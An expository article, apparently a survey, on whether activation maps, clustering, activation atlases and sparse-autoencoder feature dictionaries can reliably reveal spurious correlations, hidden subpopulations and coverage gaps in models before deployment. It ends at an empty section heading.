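# Population-level maps of model representations as a pre-deployment audit tool

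## What these maps are and what an audit asks of them

A population-level map summarizes how a neural network represents a large collection of inputs. It can be a two-dimensional picture, a set of clusters or a table of named features. Some researchers propose using these maps in pre-deployment audits, the checks that a developer or outside reviewer makes before a model goes into use. They hope that faults nobody thought to test for will show up on the map as odd regions or unexpected features.

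### From one input to millions

Each layer of a neural network takes in numbers, combines them and passes new numbers on. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one piece of an input. Many image classifiers run the same neurons over every patch of a picture, so one photograph yields hundreds of activations at one layer. Near the end, such a classifier usually merges these activations into one list for the whole image. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer produces one list per token. "Embedding" usually means the list that represents a whole image or document.

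People can learn little from a single activation, which may hold 512 numbers without units and concerns only one input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares the problem to understanding millions of numbers, for which people draw a histogram. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the small language model GPT-2, calculates that scoring 50,000 prompts on 16,000 internal features would produce a table with 800 million entries.

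### Four kinds of map

A projection gives every activation a position on a flat page, so that similar activations land close together. The usual algorithms are t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE turns the distances between activations into probabilities, high for similar pairs and low for dissimilar ones, then moves the points on the page until the probabilities computed from their positions match as closely as possible. UMAP links each activation to its nearest neighbours and lays out the network by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. The axes have no specific meaning, and two runs of UMAP on the same data give different pictures. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, warns that it can find structure in noise. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE can show very clear clusters in data that barely has any. The gaps between clusters can also mislead,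 because neither algorithm reliably preserves long distances, yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret those distances as if they were preserved.

Clustering sorts the activations into groups instead of plotting them. In k-means, a simple and common version, the analyst chooses the number of groups and the algorithm gives each one a centre. It then assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. An auditor can compare error rates between the groups. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tried this on a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A chest drain, the tube that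 doctors insert to treat the condition, appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. A radiologist had already spotted this pattern by looking through the model's mistakes, so the clustering recovered a known fault. The same procedure separated almost nothing on X-rays of limbs.

An activation atlas fills a projection of a model's activations with synthetic images. Carter and colleagues fed a million photographs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and kept one randomly chosen patch activation from each. They laid these out with UMAP, drew a grid over the layout and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they used optimisation to search for an image that would produce roughly that activation. The result is a sheet of small pictures in which animal heads give way to fur, then legs, then sand and water. The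 grid size matters because averaging over a large cell can hide an important feature. The sample matters more, because an activation that never occurred in the million photographs cannot appear in the atlas. For language models, the meaning of "atlas" has changed. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use it for a shared feature dictionary with no generated images.

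A feature dictionary describes each activation as a combination of a few features that people can name. Individual neurons don't serve well as these features because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that might respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This probably happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, or geometrically, a direction in activation space. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network trained on the first one's activations.

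The autoencoder works in three steps. Take an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers.

1. Encode: multiply $x$ by a matrix to get one score for each of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $d$.
2. Keep few: retain the $k$ largest scores and set the rest to zero. With an offset $b$, the two steps together are $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))$.
3. Reconstruct: add up the directions of the surviving features, each weighted by its score, to get $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$.

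The older training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the scores, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. In that version the encoder sets only negative scores to zero, and the penalty pushes most of the others to zero during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead used the keep-few step, which fixes the number of active features directly, so they could drop the second term. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

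This training does not name the features. Usually, a language model reads passages where a feature is active, often alongside passages where it is inactive, and proposes a label. The label can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to an explanation of this feature that covered every use of "stop". Wu and Che therefore treat labels as hypotheses to test on new examples and by intervening on the model. To turn a dictionary into a map of many documents, the analyst takes each feature's maximum or average activation over each document's tokens and puts the results in a table with one row per document.

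### Whose activations?

Any of these maps can use the audited model's activations (an own-model map) or another model's vectors for the same inputs (an external-embedding map). The choice affects what a reader can conclude from the map.

For images, the usual outside source is CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one shared space. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses such embeddings for slice discovery, the automatic search for coherent groups of inputs on which a model makes unusually many errors. The shared space lets it attach a written description to each group. For text, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) passes every document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records the document's scores on a dictionary of 65,536 features. The procedure is the same no matter which model or person wrote the document.

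An own-model map has the advantage of describing the model being audited, but a classifier learns in training to discard differences that do not help with its task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this is a problem for anyone clustering its activations. If the failing group differs from the rest in some detail of image acquisition, the network may have discarded the difference that would set the group apart. An external embedding may have kept it. But an external map of the inputs alone would look identical for a sound model and a broken one, because it contains information about the audited model only when the analyst adds that model's predictions or errors.

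### Three kinds of fault

An auditor might use a map to look for a spurious correlation, a hidden subpopulation or a coverage gap. These problems overlap, but they require different evidence.

A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the label in the data but doesn't determine it, so it can fail in use. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a blue background, which often appears with a boat but is not part of it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists others, including image textures, rare words in text and clinical habits in medical data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the idea formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the right answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment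 it adds none. A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part. A dataset full of boats on blue water therefore does not prove a fault in the model, since the model might be recognising hulls.

A hidden subpopulation is a coherent group of inputs, not labelled in the data, on which the model may behave differently. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who call the phenomenon "hidden stratification", examined a model that detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of all fractures in the test set, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of those the radiologists class as cervical. Subtle fractures are hard to see and cervical ones were less common in the data, so the model could miss more of them without relying on a misleading cue.

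A coverage gap is a kind of input or concept that matters in use and is rare or absent in the training or test data. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, ran ten benchmarks through a feature dictionary for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They found 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, that none of the benchmarks covered, including some legal concepts. Someone still has to judge which of the 314 matter for the model's intended use. The method also can't assess concepts that have no feature in the dictionary.

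A spurious correlation is a misleading pattern the model uses, a hidden subpopulation is a group on which it fails, and a coverage gap is something nobody tested. A coverage gap can exist even if the model has no faults.

The pneumothorax model shows how two of these can occur together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. The drain is a spurious cue, and the patients without one are a failing group. These patients are untreated, so a missed diagnosis is most dangerous for them. Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish groups that fail because they are rare, because the model relies on a correlated cue, or because their labels are wrong. Finding a failing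 group does not show which of these is the cause, and more data of the same kind would not fix wrong labels.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose a model is 97% accurate on 9,800 of the 10,000 cases in a test set and right half the time on the other 200. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, less than one point below that of a model that is 97% accurate on all 10,000. Even if it got all 200 wrong, its overall accuracy would fall only to 95.1%, which many developers would accept without investigating further.

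The same thing happens in real benchmarks. Bohacek and colleagues cite an analysis of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. The analysis required a list of topics. When the data record which group each case belongs to, an auditor can compute the accuracy for each group without a map.

Auditors often lack the labels they would use to group cases. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes hospitals where the patient's age, the make of the device or the quality of the image never reaches them. With a map, auditors can instead group cases by their activations and check whether the model does badly on any group.

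The alternative is a behavioural test, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one for text classifiers. Suppose a tester suspects that a film-review classifier treats the word "masterpiece" as proof of a good review. The tester collects negative reviews that contain the word and checks whether the model calls them positive more often than negative reviews without it. The tester then uses a statistical test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. This method doesn't require access to activations, but the tester must already suspect a specific problem. A map is worth adding to an audit if it identifies possible problems that the people writing behavioural tests would not have thought of, without producing too many false leads.

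### What "reliably" has to mean

Anecdotes cannot establish whether a map reliably exposes faults, because a striking discovery doesn't show how many faults the map missed. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) set out two measures in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. The discovery rate is the share of the true faults that a method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of its reported faults that are not real. For example, a model might have four faults, and a method might report ten groups. If six of those groups together cover three of the faults and the other four match nothing, the discovery rate is 75% and the false discovery rate is 40%. Both measures are necessary because a method could find every fault by reporting nearly every group it can form.

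Deciding what counts as a match takes some judgement. Plumb and colleagues require that enough of a reported group's images lie inside a true fault, and that the matching groups together cover enough of that fault. Calculating the false discovery rate is harder, because it requires a complete list of the model's true faults, and researchers don't start with one for a model trained on ordinary data. They therefore plant faults in models where they can control everything else.

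Even with good rates, the person reading the map still has to describe correctly what a group of inputs have in common and what the model does with them. Li and colleagues note that clinicians may be able to see from groups found only in a model's activations that cases differ, but not what failed or why. Selection can also mislead a reader. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors might return only the other 10%, and a reader who saw only those could conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. Or the model may fail on all zebras, while the cluster happens to contain the ones with people nearby. A developer who acts on that cluster will collect more pictures of zebras with people and leave much of the fault unfixed.

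## What a map can and cannot show in principle

Some limits on population-level maps are mathematical and hold no matter how skilled the reader is. Most have a partial remedy, but it requires something besides the activations, such as the model's outputs, more inputs or knowledge of the subject.

### A model can represent a cue without using it

Two hypothetical classifiers decide whether a photograph shows a boat. They share every layer except the last, and the final shared layer computes two numbers, $h = (o, b)$. $o$ is 1 if the photograph contains a boat-shaped object and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 if the background is water and −1 otherwise. Classifier A uses $o$ as its score and classifier B uses $b$. Each outputs "boat" when its score is positive.

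The two classifiers compute the same activations, so any projection, clustering or feature dictionary of $h$ is the same for both. They also give the same answers for boats at sea and cars on roads. But if someone edits a photograph to move a boat from the sea to a car park, $h$ changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. A still answers "boat" but B does not, and no map of $h$ can reveal this fault.

To tell the classifiers apart, an auditor can weight each activation by its effect on the output. The gradient $\partial s / \partial h_i$ measures how much the score $s$ changes per unit of change in the $i$-th number. The weighted activation is the product of the two:

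$$a_i = h_i \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_i}$$

A's gradient is $(1, 0)$, which gives $a = (o, 0)$. B's gradient is $(0, 1)$, which gives $a = (0, b)$. A map of these products separates A's photographs by object and B's by background.

The products are exact here because both scores are linear. In a deep network, the gradient describes only very small changes around one input. For example, a third classifier might count how many of the two cues are present and cap its score at 1. For a boat at sea the count is 2, so a small change in either cue leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the classifier depends on the cues and removing both would change its answer. The auditor still has to change the background and see what happens to the output, which is a behavioural test.

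Real networks can closely resemble this example. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. An ordinarily trained network averaged 98.1% accuracy but reached only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers replaced the last layer and trained the new one on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common, which raised the worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so a map of the activations that feed the last layer would look the same before and after retraining.

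Kirichenko and colleagues also tested what the networks had learned about the birds themselves. One network, trained on images in which the background always matched the bird, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the same birds against plain grey. It could recognise the birds well but relied mostly on the background when there was one. Retraining the last layer also helped a language model on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" are the misleading cue. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

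A network's reliance on a misleading cue is not always due to its last layer alone. Image classifiers often go by texture when an object's texture and shape conflict. Retraining a network's last layer on images without their usual textures raised the share of these conflicts it decided by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations. Real activations may not separate the object from the cue as neatly as $h$ does.

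### A rare group can be missing from the sample

A map can only display inputs that someone ran through the model. If a group makes up a share $p$ of all inputs, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains none of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a group makes up 0.1% of inputs, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 inputs includes none from that group is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With a sample of 3,000, it falls to about 5%.

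An auditor will rarely notice a group from a single member. If the auditor ignores clusters with fewer than 25 members, since small clusters often form by accident, the sample needs 25,000 inputs to contain 25 members of this group on average. At that size, the chance of getting at least 25 is slightly above 50%, and raising it to 95% takes about 34,000 inputs. These figures assume that the clustering puts the whole group in a cluster of its own.

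Sampling patches makes the problem worse. The InceptionV1 atlas used one patch from each of a million photographs. A cue that appears in 0.1% of photographs and fills one in a hundred of the patches in those photographs would contribute about ten activations, which the grid would then average with neighbouring activations.

Computing activations doesn't require labels, so an auditor can often map far more inputs than anyone could check by hand. The auditor still needs labels to estimate a group's error rate, and small groups give imprecise estimates. If a model is 90% accurate on some group, a sample of 25 members measures that accuracy with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points.

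The auditor can also deliberately collect more examples of a rare group, but only after suspecting that the group matters. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the rarest of its four combinations of bird and background accounts for only 56 of them. A random sample of 1,000 images would include about 12 of those, while someone who already suspected that the background mattered could take all 56. If the data contain no examples of a group, no sample size will help. An auditor can find that gap only by comparing the data with something else, such as inputs from actual use or a list of what the data should contain.

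### Flattening activations onto a page

Suppose the sample is large enough. Drawing it in two dimensions can still hide a group or invent one. The formula that t-SNE uses to turn distances into probabilities explains many of the side effects. For two activations $i$ and $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$, the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

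t-SNE sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Users choose this number, called the perplexity, and typically set it between 5 and 50.

t-SNE gives each point a neighborhood width, small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, which evens out the sizes of clusters on the page. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they come out about the same size. An auditor therefore can't conclude from cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot that the model represents one class as more varied than another.

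The same formula produces the false clusters mentioned earlier. If every squared distance grows by a constant $C$, the numerator and every term in the denominator are multiplied by the same factor, $\exp(-C / 2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the map doesn't change. For example, if squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, adding 100 makes them 101 and 104. The points are now almost equidistant, but t-SNE draws the same well-separated clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* notes that this property may also be useful for filtering out noise in high-dimensional data. In the paper's preliminary experiments, UMAP drew similar clusters for a real dataset and for an altered version whose points were nearly equidistant.

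t-SNE can also hide outliers. The neighbour probabilities for each point must add up to 1, so even a point far from everything else gets neighbours, and t-SNE places it near them. The paper illustrates this with data on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were frauds. The researchers plotted a sample of 5,050 transactions that included 50 frauds, nearly six times the rate in the full data. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with ordinary transactions. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto the directions in which it varies most, kept most of them apart. An auditor looking for a small group of strange inputs would have done better with PCA here.

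A map also depends on its settings. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from a single cloud in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot showed dramatic clumps. They also plotted three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed these relative distances correctly when each cluster had 50 points, but none of the settings they tried did when each had 200. They recommend looking at several plots with different perplexities.

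Repeating the projection reveals only some of these errors. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the plot is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. An auditor who sees the same clusters in five runs could therefore still be looking at an artefact.

The sharpest argument about these tools comes from single-cell genomics, where each cell is a list of gene counts, much as each input to a network is a list of activations. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found that, on average, fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data were still among its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. They also compared cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. In one version of the data the two kinds were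 well mixed, but the map pulled them apart. In a version with different scaling, the full data contained separate populations and the map blended them. An auditor who overlays training data and real-world data on one map to look for a coverage gap could therefore see a gap that isn't there or miss a real one.

To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP plots are, Chari and Pachter wrote an algorithm that arranges cells in the outline of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as those plots did.

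Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected to the measures. They argued that people mostly use these maps to see groups, so a fair test should check whether a cell's neighbours on the map belong to the same type. More than 90% did with t-SNE and UMAP, compared with fewer than 62% with either the elephant or two-dimensional PCA. The exact neighbours changed a great deal, but the new ones were usually nearby in the full data. Because the cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, the researchers repeated the test on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

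Both sides agree that nobody should infer distances from the map, but they disagree about using it to explore data. Chari and Pachter call the maps counterproductive for exploration, while Lause and colleagues endorse them as a source of hypotheses that the analyst then checks in the full data. The second position seems reasonable for auditing, except that an auditor who checks the full activations will expose a false cluster but has no prompt to look for a group that the map has merged into a larger one. It is safer to run the clustering or outlier search on the full activations and use the map only to display the results, as Chari and Pachter suggest for clusters of cells.

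### Prominent features can hide important ones

Working in the full activation space still leaves a problem, because most methods favour whatever varies most there. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether variation is a good guide to importance. They trained a small network to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary digits. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. They continued training until the network answered both perfectly on new lists, so both features mattered equally to its behaviour.

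Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard feature around 5%. A two-dimensional PCA plot of the activations showed two clean clusters that matched the easy answer, and the hard answer had no visible effect. Someone reading that plot would think the network computed only the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two dimensions, the network still got every easy answer right, but it did no better than chance on the hard ones until they restored at least two more dimensions. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better than PCA at first, but it also missed that feature once the network had enough easy features to learn.

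Although the hard feature was small, Lampinen and colleagues could shift the activations along its direction to flip the network's answer to the hard question on every test input without changing its answer to the easy one. This took a smaller shift than flipping the easy answers did.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn simple features first, and those go on to dominate. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also take several forms inside the network, which spreads it over more dimensions. Even when the network learned both perfectly, features present in 10% of the training data explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%, so a rare cue may be hard to see on a map.

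No simple correction will undo this bias, because its direction can change. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. In plain convolutional networks, colour dominated, as expected of the easiest feature. In ResNets, whose layers can pass information forward unchanged, shape dominated, even though it was the slowest feature to learn. When the pictures contained three objects and the questions changed, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead.

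The bias may sometimes help an audit, because shortcuts are often simpler than the intended solution, so a network may represent a misleading background more prominently than the object. But a complicated or rare shortcut could be obscured by harmless features. A prominent cluster is also weak evidence that the model relies on the feature that defines it. Weighting activations by their effect on the output should reduce the problem, since the output is more sensitive to changes along the hard feature's direction.

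Lampinen and colleagues doubt that feature dictionaries avoid the bias, even though dictionaries list features separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce squared reconstruction error, and reconstructing a feature that varies a lot reduces that error more than reconstructing one that varies a little. This gives one reason why a dictionary might lack a concept that the model uses, though they did not test it.

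### Data alone do not identify the misleading cue

Even if a map displays every cue clearly, the auditor still has to decide which cues are misleading, and the data may not contain the answer. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this with an example about coloured handwritten digits. Each image has a shape (0 or 1), a colour (red or green) and a label. Half the images come from each of two sources, but nobody recorded which image came from which source. The paper describes two worlds that could have produced these data.

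| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, first source | 75% | 80% |
| World 1, second source | 75% | 90% |
| World 1, combined | 75% | 85% |
| World 2, first source | 80% | 85% |
| World 2, second source | 70% | 85% |
| World 2, combined | 75% | 85% |

In world 1 the shape determines the label, apart from some random errors, and colour is the spurious cue. In world 2 the roles are reversed. The combined data are identical in both worlds, including the share of images on which both cues agree with the label (63.75%) and the share on which neither does (3.75%). Any method that uses only the images and labels must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and will be wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever data mix genuine and spurious features in this way, a different process with different genuine features could have produced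 the same data.

They then built both worlds and tested several methods on data in which the spurious cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. One method, EIIL, is designed to infer the sources from an ordinarily trained model. It scored 67.2% when shape was the genuine cue and 17.8% when colour was. Its design implicitly assumes which kind of feature is spurious, and that assumption held in only one world. A method given the true sources scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

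As the table shows, knowing the source helps because the genuine cue agrees with the label equally often in both sources, while the spurious cue doesn't. Lin and colleagues show that when nobody has recorded the sources, another variable, such as the time or location at which each example was collected, can take their place if it meets two conditions. First, the variable must add no information about the label once the genuine features are known. Second, for each spurious feature, there must be a way to group the data by this variable so that the feature's relation to the label differs between groups.

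How well this works depends on the variable. In one test, the researchers trained models to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. An ordinarily trained model was right 47.6% of the time in its worst test group. Their method did no better than that with one extra attribute of each face, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven. A method that was given the person's gender reached 75.0%. In a test with satellite images, location worked better than climate. The researchers say this is because climate is directly informative about the type of land, which breaks the first condition.

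A map of activations can't substitute for this information, because the analyst computes the map from the same inputs. It might show shape and colour as two clear features without showing which one is the shortcut. The person reading the map often supplies the missing information. A radiologist who sees a cluster of images with chest drains knows that a drain is inserted after the diagnosis, and therefore that a model for diagnosing new patients shouldn't depend on one. A reader without that knowledge could see the same cluster and mistake the drain for a legitimate sign of disease.

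### Chance findings among thousands of features

An auditor with a large map can compare error rates across dozens of clusters or test thousands of features for a link with some label. Some clusters or features will look suspicious by chance. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of inputs, entirely at random, and the auditor divides 1,000 inputs into 40 clusters of 25. The chance that at least one cluster has an error rate of 24% or more is about three in four. That cluster would look like a hidden subpopulation with more than twice the usual error rate.

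The simplest protection is to search for bad clusters in one half of the data and measure their error rates in the other half. If a cluster's high error rate was due to chance, its rate in the second half will usually be about 10%. This works well when a search produces a handful of candidates, but it leaves less data for each step, and rare groups already have few examples.

Testing every feature in a large dictionary can produce many false associations. If 32,000 features have no connection with a label, and the test accepts any association that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 1,600 of them will pass. If the dictionary also contains 100 features with a real connection and the test finds 80 of them, about 95% of the reported associations will be false.

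Statisticians often control the false discovery rate, so that on average no more than a chosen share $q$ of the reported findings are false. Requiring evidence strong enough to make even one false finding unlikely would discard many real ones. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts with a p-value for each feature, the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $q/m$, and reports that feature and all those before it. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain simple ways, but features in a dictionary can overlap in more complicated ways.

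Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a method called knockoffs that allows for such overlap. For each feature, the analyst generates a fake one, the knockoff, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other features. The analyst creates the knockoffs without looking at the labels, so the knockoffs contain no extra information about the labels. The analyst then trains a single model to predict the labels from all the real and fake features together. Each real feature's score, $W_j$, is the size of its weight in this model minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

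If a feature has no real connection with the labels, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have large positive ones. The method reports every feature whose score is at least $\tau$, the smallest positive threshold that keeps the estimated share of false findings at or below $q$:

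$$\tau = \min\left\{t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q\right\}$$

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled as positive or negative. With $q$ set to 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 features it examined. The method limits false findings but gives no guarantee about missed ones, so some of the features it didn't select may have a weaker connection to sentiment. The result therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters carry no relevant signal.

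The experiment also kept only the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 features, because the method needs more examples than features. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this may discard rare but important features, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to find. The knockoffs rely on the assumption that the features' scores follow a bell curve. Scores that are zero for most inputs don't follow one, so the 10% guarantee is approximate.

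The 129 features are associated with the sentiment of the reviews, but this doesn't establish that Pythia uses them. To look for faults, an auditor could replace the sentiment labels with a record of the model's errors. Even then, statistical control would remove only chance associations. A spurious correlation is a real pattern in the data, so it would pass the test, and more data would make it look more convincing.

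## Case reports of faults first seen on a map

Despite these limits, researchers have used population-level maps to find faults in trained models. A case is stronger evidence that maps are useful for auditing if nobody knew of the fault before looking at the map, and if somebody then changed the input and saw the model's answer change. Without this input test, the map may only show a cue that the model represents but doesn't use.

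### Baseballs, air tanks and noodles

The best-known cases come from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Its atlas of InceptionV1 is a grid in which each cell groups similar activations from image patches and shows one generated image for the group. The patches come from photographs in ImageNet, the 1,000-class dataset the network was trained on.

The technique for generating these images is called feature inversion. An optimiser adjusts an image again and again to raise a score. If $v$ is the cell's average activation and $h$ is the activation that the current image produces, the score is

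$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

This is the dot product of $h$ and $v$ multiplied by the $n$-th power of the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine gives direction more weight, because the dot product alone would give a high score to any image that produces a very large activation in roughly the right direction.

Each cell also carries the name of a class. To choose it, the researchers used the same product of activation and gradient that separated the two boat classifiers, added up over all neurons. For a class $c$ with score $s_c$, the attribution of an activation is

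$$\sum_i h_i \, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_i}$$

The atlas averages this over each cell and prints the name of the class with the highest value. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a patch of texture without its surroundings is weak evidence of the class.

The full atlas is too crowded to search for faults, so Carter and colleagues also made atlases for single classes. One version keeps only the activations that support the chosen class more than any other. This can leave out useful clues, such as activations for fish in pictures of snorkellers, because they may support a fish class more strongly. Another version keeps every activation that contributes a lot to the chosen class, even if it supports another class more. To compare two classes, the researchers arranged activations from left to right by which class they favoured, and used t-SNE to put similar ones at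 similar heights.

Comparing pairs of classes in the atlas revealed three oddities. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side contained something round, shiny and metallic, labelled "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be recognising air tanks with features it also used for locomotives. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side contained what looked like a baseball, probably because red stitching on white leather resembles white teeth in a pink mouth. In the comparison of "wok" with "frying pan", the wok side contained noodles.

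To check these readings, the researchers pasted small pictures onto photographs. A small baseball in a photograph of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Noodles in the corner of a frying-pan photograph had a weaker effect. The researchers also tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches switched the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise to check whether any patch would work just by covering part of the object.

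OpenAI, whose researchers made the atlas with colleagues at Google, reports that the noodle patch changed the model's classification 45% of the time, and that some other patches did so up to 93% of the time. The noodles are more relevant to an audit than the stronger patches because people cook noodles in frying pans, while few photographs contain both a whale and a baseball. This spurious correlation could therefore cause errors in ordinary use, although food in a pan may not have the same effect as a patch in the corner of a picture.

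The tests show that these cues affect InceptionV1's answers, but not that an atlas is a good way to find such cues. Carter and colleagues say that some comparisons revealed no usable patch, that some suspicious pictures had no effect, and that a more systematic search would probably find more. They claim that the atlas revealed this kind of weakness before they knew to look for it.

The baseball was easy to notice because it is unrelated to sharks, but a cue that normally appears with the object is harder to judge. In Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the atlas for "ibex" contains rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur, and the one for "red fox" contains woods and snow. The network might be using the landscape as harmless supporting evidence, or it might fail on an ibex in a zoo. A reader can't tell which from the atlas and may not think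 to ask.

The atlas also showed signs of a coverage gap in the training data. Carter and colleagues noticed that the generated pictures of people had a uniform skin colour, and suspected that the training photographs caused this. That would be worth following up in an audit, but the pictures alone can't confirm it, because the averaging and the optimisation could also have removed variation.

Two of the limits they describe would matter a great deal to an auditor. An atlas shows common combinations of neurons but not how those combinations are built up, so it gives little help in imagining new ones, such as the whale with a baseball, which a person had to think of. Similar features also appear in unrelated places in atlases of different layers or models, so a developer who retrained the network to remove the noodle shortcut couldn't simply compare the old and new atlases side by side to see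 whether the shortcut was gone.

Other limits are less serious. An atlas takes several minutes to several hours to make, and 100,000 activations were often enough. The researchers also tried k-means and other clustering methods instead of the grid, but found the pictures harder to interpret. They judged readability subjectively, so the clusters might still have been better at isolating faults.

### Clustering the model's reasons

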